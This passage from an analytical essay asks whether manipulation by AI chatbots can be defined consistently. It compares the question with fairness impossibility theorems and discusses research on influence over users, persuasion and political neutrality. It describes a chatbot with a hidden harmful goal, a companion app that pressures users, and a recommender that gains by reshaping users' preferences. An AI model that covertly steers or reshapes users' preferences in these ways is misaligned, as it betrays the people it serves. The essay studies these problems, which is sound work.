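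Tannenbaum and colleagues call this "partisan nudge bias" and think people confuse their attitude to a method with their attitude to its goal. If so, people might correct themselves when someone points out the confusion. A liberal who has accepted a default that serves a liberal policy would find it awkward to condemn the same default when it serves a conservative one.

But considering the goal isn't always a mistake, as Noggle's point about guilt trips and immoral plans suggests. The political cues are also harder to remove outside an experiment, because the campaign chatbot can't ask people to vote for a candidate without naming the candidate.

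A bigger limitation is that the participants judged whether nudges were ethical, not whether they were manipulative. Chicago Booth's *Your Politics Are Showing* connects the research with the complaint that nudges manipulate people, but the two judgements can differ, as in Sunstein's kidnapper case. The international surveys by Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and others have the same limitation. They found that majorities in most of the countries approved of most nudges, with lower support in Denmark, Hungary and Japan. But a Dane and a Korean who disagree about whether to allow a nudge might still agree about whether it is manipulative.

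In an unpublished experiment, Klenk, Liu and Hancock came closer by asking participants about manipulation itself. The participants agreed about Iago but for different reasons, so they could easily disagree about the companion app, which pressures its users without necessarily deceiving them.

People may also judge a chatbot differently because they know different things about it. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. During the conversation, some of them saw notices about the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no notices, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical and less well-intentioned. They may partly have been repeating the warning in the notices. Even so, a fair test of whether different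 values lead people to disagree about what counts as manipulation would have to give everyone the same facts.

### Telling noise, vagueness and values apart

When two people label the same message differently, one of them may have been careless or tired. This is noise. Or the word may have no exact boundary, and they have drawn the line in different places, which is vagueness. Or they may hold different values. A simple way to picture this is to treat each person's rating of a message as a sum:

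rating = message + strictness + values + noise

"Message" is how manipulative people generally find the message, and "strictness" is how readily this person calls things manipulative. "Values" is what the person adds or subtracts because of their views on the message's goal or methods, and "noise" is the random part.

If noise were the main problem, people would often change their answers when they saw the same message again, and averaging more labellers' answers would help a lot. Khanna and colleagues tried to limit noise by advising their students to label no more than 20 conversations a day.

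If vagueness were the main problem, people would rank messages in much the same order but draw the line at different points. The thresholds of Wang and colleagues' students fit this pattern, and so do the near misses in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. People can also understand a question differently. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people labelled 300 conversations between AI agents, and one question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automated scorer counted offers made at any time, but people consistently ignored offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. One more sentence in the instructions would probably have prevented this disagreement.

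If people disagreed mainly because of their values, their labels would depend on their politics, religion or views about emotion. A more exact rule might get them to give the same labels, but some would then object to the rule.

| Main cause | The same person labels a message again | Everyone gets a more exact rule | The same message supports the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The answer often changes | Helps only a little | No consistent effect |
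| Vagueness | The answer is mostly stable, except near the line | People agree much more | No consistent effect |
| Different values | The answer is stable | People may give the same labels but dispute the rule | The answer changes with the labeller's politics |

Vagueness seems to explain the results from the labelled dialogues best, but those dialogues were unlikely to reveal a conflict of values. Five students, or four researchers who work together, probably agree on many of the values that people across a country dispute.

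A study that could separate these causes might recruit a few thousand people from several countries. Some weeks before showing them any conversations, the researchers would ask about their politics and how acceptable they think it is to use fear or guilt to influence someone. Everyone would then read the same conversations and learn the same facts about each chatbot, including its goal. They would say whether each message was manipulative and, separately, whether it was wrong and whether its goal was good. The messages should include some chosen at random as well as difficult ones, so that the researchers could estimate how much people agree outside the study.

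The campaign chatbot would supply pairs of messages that are identical except that one supports a left-wing candidate and the other a right-wing one. Each person would see only one message from a pair. If people on the left and right each called the other side's version manipulative more often, noise or vagueness could hardly explain the difference. Everyone would also label some messages again two weeks later to measure the noise.

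Half of the participants would receive a detailed rule with examples. Under this rule, an appeal to guilt might be manipulative if it relies on a false belief or continues after the person has asked for it to stop. If the participants given the rule agreed with one another much more than the others did, the vagueness of the term "manipulation" would explain much of the original disagreement. The researchers would then ask those given the rule whether it classifies the right cases as manipulation.

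Swapping the candidates would reveal only disagreements about goals. Nearly everyone shares the stop-smoking chatbot's goal, and those who object to its pictures do so because the pictures use fear. In this case, the researchers could check whether people's earlier answers about fear predict how they label the pictures and whether they accept the rule.

If the rule made labellers agree more and few people objected to it, developers could solve most of the problem by writing better instructions. But if people applied the rule in the same way and disagreed along political lines about whether to accept it, more training would only make labellers better at applying a standard that many of them reject.

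## Whether an impossibility result like the one for fairness applies

Even if people applied each criterion for manipulation in the same way, the criteria might conflict, so that no chatbot could satisfy them all. Researchers studying algorithmic fairness found a similar conflict when they proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness can hold together only in special cases. Such a proof is called an impossibility result, and one might expect a similar one for manipulation.

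### Two demands that a risk score can't meet

The argument about fairness began with two accurate findings about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating did reoffend.

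Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could happen with one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders that the tool misses. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend that the tool rates as high-risk.

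Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, where 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend. In both groups, 80% of its high-risk ratings are correct and it misses 20% of reoffenders. In the first group, it rates 400 of the 500 reoffenders as high-risk. Since those 400 are 80% of its high-risk ratings, it must also give that rating to 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 20%. In the second group, it rates 160 of the 200 reoffenders as high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend, or 5%. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a damaging label in the first group, even though the tool's high-risk ratings are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders.

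One could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% as well, but high-risk ratings would then be correct more often in that group than in the second. If the tool still catches 400 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly flags only 25 people, 94% of its high-risk ratings there are correct, compared with 80% in the second group. A judge would then have reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria.

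Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should reoffend in each group. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the tool predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. They can approximately meet them only if one of those two cases approximately holds. This is true however the scores are calculated, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

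This is a theorem because anyone can check each condition by counting, one set of scores has to meet all of them, and no choice of tool changes the base rates. People can dispute the base rates, since studies often count arrests and police may arrest members of one group more readily, but the conflict remains as long as the recorded rates differ. A court can't avoid it by giving everyone the same score either. The averages would then be equal, but one score can't match two different base rates.

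### Why a silent chatbot passes

The criteria for manipulation give different answers about the companion app, but this is only a disagreement about which test to use. A developer who can't choose a test can require the app to pass all of them. An app that replies to every goodbye with "Goodbye" passes them all, because it hides nothing, exploits no bias, bypasses nobody's reason and harms nobody.

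The fairness conditions require certain quantities to be equal, whereas the usual criteria for manipulation only forbid certain messages. Each new prohibition leaves a chatbot with fewer permitted messages, but it can always satisfy them all by sending none. A conflict can arise only if we also require the chatbot to do something, most obviously to be useful.

Whether usefulness conflicts with the prohibitions depends on the job. A maths tutor can probably explain its methods, tell students only true things and still teach well. The stop-smoking chatbot may have more trouble. Suppose a user has read the statistics many times without effect, and only a frightening picture would get him to quit. If we count that much fear as manipulation, the chatbot can't both help him quit and avoid manipulating him. Another user may quit after reading a leaflet. The trade-off varies from person to person,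 and nobody could prove that it holds in general.

Many people would also say that the campaign chatbot misleads voters if they use it as a reference work and it says nothing when they ask about its candidate's fraud conviction. If omissions can count as manipulation, a chatbot can't be sure of passing by staying silent, and a conflict between criteria becomes easier to imagine.

### Serving someone whose wishes change

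*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether an AI system can be useful without unwanted influence. It models a person who can be in several states of mind and who rates the system's actions differently in each. Those actions can move the person from one state to another.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every further one at 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 the first time and gains 100 each time after that, so from the third time onwards its total is higher than if it had not changed him. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterwards he would want it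 always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no way of behaving is best according to every version of the person.

They compare eight goals that developers could give a system, each of which gives authority to a different version of the person.

| Whose judgement the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, added up over time | It pays to make people easier to please |
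| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early wishes can become locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they change | Doing almost nothing may be all that is left |
| The person right now, with no regard for the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
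| One version of the person that the developer considers the right one | The developer has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Doing nothing may be all that is left |

Serving a person's original wishes can harm them, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, and he will be miserable. Making the system short-sighted, as some researchers have suggested, is not enough either. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will still offer clickbait, even if this makes users trust it less later.

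The last goal in the table matters most here because it tries to avoid taking sides between the versions. We can test it on the woman who meant to spend half an hour a day on the companion app. Suppose she would have kept to half an hour without encouragement. An app that draws her into three hours then fails the goal, because it leaves her with 4 instead of 10 by her January values, using the earlier numbers. The app therefore has to leave her alone, even though her March self would have preferred the longer conversations.

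This resembles the fairness result. If all versions of a person agree, a system can help without wronging any of them, just as a risk score can meet every fairness condition if the base rates are equal. If they disagree enough, the system can avoid wronging any of them only by doing nothing. But we can count how many people reoffend, whereas someone has to decide which possible versions of a person deserve a say. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dreads at first and later loves, few people would want the teacher to stop.

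Carroll and colleagues show by example that each of the eight goals sometimes leads to unwanted influence or to excessive caution. This isn't an impossibility theorem either, because a ninth goal might do better. They do prove a theorem about incentives. In a simple class of cases, a system that adds up a person's ratings over a long enough period does best by influencing them if they would then give higher ratings in the long run than they ever could without the influence. This explains why developers should expect the problem, but it doesn't show that any criteria for manipulation conflict. They conclude that developers must either be very cautious or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

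### A prosecutor who hides nothing

A case from the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) raises the opposite worry, that someone could be cleared by nearly every test for manipulation and still steer people for his own ends. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

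With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better than either. He designs a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three out of seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the test then points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees such a result, she correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is

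30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

At 50% she has no reason to prefer acquittal, and by assumption she convicts. (A prosecutor who didn't want to rely on that assumption could make the test slightly more accurate and win almost as often.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor wants convictions, and she knows exactly how he designed the test.

| Criterion | Does the prosecutor's conduct meet it? |
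|---|---|
| Bypassing rational agency | No, because the judge weighs the result correctly |
| Exploiting biases | No, because she has none |
| Hidden intent | No, because she knows his aim and his method |
| Deception | No, because the report is true and her estimate is accurate |
| Harm to her interests | It depends on the baseline |
| Klenk's carelessness about reasons | Yes, because he chose the test only for the convictions it would bring |

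The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, since she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right with no test, by acquitting everyone, so the test leaves her no worse off. But a full investigation would have let her decide all 100 correctly. The 30 innocent people she convicts are much worse off, but they aren't the people the prosecutor persuaded.

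Kamenica and Gentzkow say the prosecutor acts "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". Anyone who agrees that this is manipulation can't point to a flaw in the judge's reasoning or to anything she doesn't know about his methods. They have to say that he owed the court a better investigation, which is a claim about the duties of prosecutors. So most of the criteria for manipulation may be too easy to pass, whereas the fairness conditions are so strict that no risk score meets all of them.

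In the model, a persuader also can't move a rational audience towards him on average if it knows how he works and has accurate expectations. The judge's estimate is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the rest, which averages out at the 30% she started with. But real audiences do move, as in the large UK experiments, where chatbots reliably shifted opinions towards the side they argued for. Participants may have allowed too little for the chatbots' one-sidedness, or they may have heard good arguments that they hadn't expected.

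*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the same theory to evaluate how well language models persuade, and notes that a persuader's best strategy is often carefully designed partial transparency. But the theory fits the campaign chatbot only if the chatbot is bound in the way the prosecutor is, who commits to a test before he knows the result and can't suppress it afterwards. A chatbot that already has the facts and leaves out the bad ones isn't bound in this way, and a perfectly rational voter would assume the worst about any subject it avoids. The comparison works better if the campaign fixes and publishes the chatbot's instructions in advance.

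### Neutral answers about politics

The campaign chatbot is openly partisan, but many people would like other chatbots to be neutral about politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that they can't be. A moderate position is still political, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. We also can't check whether a system is neutral in effect or intent, because its effects are uncertain and nobody can fully establish intent. The paper also gives technical reasons, including that training data is biased and that a model balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

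These are philosophical and practical arguments, so the word "impossible" in the title doesn't refer to a theorem. Fisher and colleagues think neutrality comes in degrees and suggest eight ways to approximate it, such as refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views or labelling an answer as biased. They rate each on whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control. None does well on all five. The best is to give every user the same answer, which falls short only on control. Fisher and colleagues define each method in mathematical notation, but they rate the methods by their own judgement rather than deriving the ratings from the definitions.

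They say refusal is fair, which seems to conflict with their claim that inaction favours the stronger side. The two claims can both be true if "fair" describes the answer itself in the first and the answer's effects in the second. They also warn that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased overall, even if no single refusal is biased.

If Fisher and colleagues are right, no chatbot can be perfectly neutral, but a definition of manipulation still could be. A rule against false claims about polling places isn't neutral in its effects, since it will hurt whichever party makes more of them, but people from both parties can apply it and reach the same verdicts. The arguments against neutral chatbots are a problem for a definition only if it uses neutrality as its standard of good influence, for instance by calling a political answer manipulative unless it is balanced.

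### Theorems close to the subject

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an impossibility theorem about criteria for what counts as manipulating people. Some theorems concern manipulation in another sense. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a 1970s result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. With three or more options, broad classes of voting rules sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences, unless a single voter decides everything. Economists call this misreporting manipulation, but the voter is exploiting a procedure and doesn't need to influence what anyone thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about wants and biases is more relevant, but it limits what we can learn from behaviour and doesn't show that criteria conflict.

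The closest recent theorem concerns harmful advice. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that can't tell whether a user wants to defend against harm or cause it. In one of their examples, a user asks which tactics a coworker might use to make him unhappy, so that he can prepare. A user who wants to torment a coworker could ask the same question.

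In their model, the defender and the attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither may be able to work out the best strategy unaided. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three things can't all be true:

- the AI's advice always lets the defender find her best strategy;
- there is at least one game in which the advice doesn't let the attacker find his;
- the same advice is available to both.

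The proof relies on the fact that anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can fairly easily calculate the attacker's. It assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. If the attacker needs help, any two of the conditions can hold together. The AI can advise only the defender, advise everyone or, like the silent chatbot, advise nobody.

The conflict depends on how much help we demand from an AI. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could deliberately give imperfect advice, but they note that users might see this as a kind of manipulation. This is an example of how a rule against one kind of harm can lead a system to break another rule.

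*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) has a result that comes closer to covertness. It studies an assistant that shares its user's goals completely. Suppose we forbid the assistant to take any action that shows the user less than another action with the same effects would. The paper proves that the best possible assistant sometimes has to break this rule. For example, an assistant that can't speak might cover a thermometer when a storm is coming, and the user might have learned what this means. The assistant hides the temperature to warn her about the storm, which is more important.

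However, the conflict disappears if we judge the assistant's behaviour as a whole and not each action separately. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is then always a best way to behave that doesn't interfere with what the user can observe. So a developer who found honesty and helpfulness incompatible might only have written the honesty rule badly. It is harder to dismiss their finding that, if a user makes more mistakes when she has all the information, an assistant may help her most by withholding some of it. Someone who thinks the user is entitled to all the information will object, even if she decides better without it.

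Other recent work finds similar conflicts between goals. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under certain safety rules and real uncertainty, an AI agent can't combine choosing the best actions, reporting its confidence accurately and never asking for approval. It can achieve any two of these. *Trilemma* (2026) places agents in situations designed so that they can be honest, keep a secret or finish their task, but not all three. Its experiments therefore show how agents choose, but don't prove that such conflicts are unavoidable elsewhere.

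### What a theorem about manipulation would need

A comparable proof about manipulation would need criteria stated so exactly that people who disagree about values could check each one and get the same result. It would also have to require the system to act, since otherwise the system could meet the criteria by staying silent. The fairness result depends on unequal base rates, and a proof about manipulation would need a similar fact, probably one about human psychology that developers can't change. Finally, it would help to show that a system could meet the remaining requirements if any one of them were dropped. Otherwise the impossibility might come from a single absurd requirement.

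A surgeon describing an operation nearly provides an example of such an impossibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate and 60% do when they hear the fatality rate. Suppose also that we require her to tell patients the odds but forbid her to steer them by her choice of words. We count her as not steering them if the share who choose the operation is within 5 percentage points of what it would be under any other accurate wording.

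No wording passes. The two rates give results 20 points apart, so each rules out the other. A compromise that led 70% to choose the operation would be 10 points away from both, so it fails too. In general, no wording passes if two accurate wordings give results that differ by more than twice the permitted gap. The conflict comes from imposing both requirements, since silence would satisfy the rule about steering and any accurate wording would satisfy the duty to inform.

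The proof is valid, but it mainly shows that the rule about steering is a bad one. A surgeon who gives both figures and lets the patient think about them fails the test, although she seems to have done nothing wrong. If we instead required her to avoid the wordings that move patients furthest in either direction, she would pass. The fairness theorem is much more troubling because ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on demands that many people still find reasonable after seeing the proof. A theorem about manipulation would need criteria with the same kind of support, and philosophers haven't yet stated any that are both exact and widely accepted.

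### Choosing between criteria

Fairness may be more useful as an example of a dispute that can persist when everyone agrees on the facts. ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on how many people COMPAS had rated correctly. They disagreed about whether it mattered more that people who did not reoffend had the same risk of being wrongly rated high-risk in both groups, or that a given rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say how to resolve such a conflict, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

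People might likewise agree on everything the companion app does and how it learned to do it, and still disagree about whether manipulation requires intent or only carelessness. More data won't settle which criterion to use, just as more data about defendants wouldn't have ended the argument about COMPAS.

Preventing manipulation is easier than ensuring fairness in one respect, because developers can apply every criterion at once if they accept a less useful product. But choosing a criterion for manipulation takes a value judgement, and applying it often takes another. With fairness, a socialist and a libertarian who count the same records will get the same false-positive rate, whatever they think of it. If they agree to forbid the exploitation of biases, they may still disagree about whether the shopping assistant's customer is biased.

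The fairness theorem also applies directly to any tool that detects manipulation. Suppose a regulator runs a detector on the campaign chatbots of two parties, and both parties accept the same definition. Half of the first party's messages and 20% of the second's are manipulative. If the detector is as reliable and thorough for both parties as the risk tool was for both groups, it will wrongly flag 20% of the first party's innocent messages but only 5% of the second's. The first party will call this biased. If the regulator lowers the first party's rate to 5% without missing any more manipulative messages, the second party will complain that the detector is less reliable when it flags their messages.
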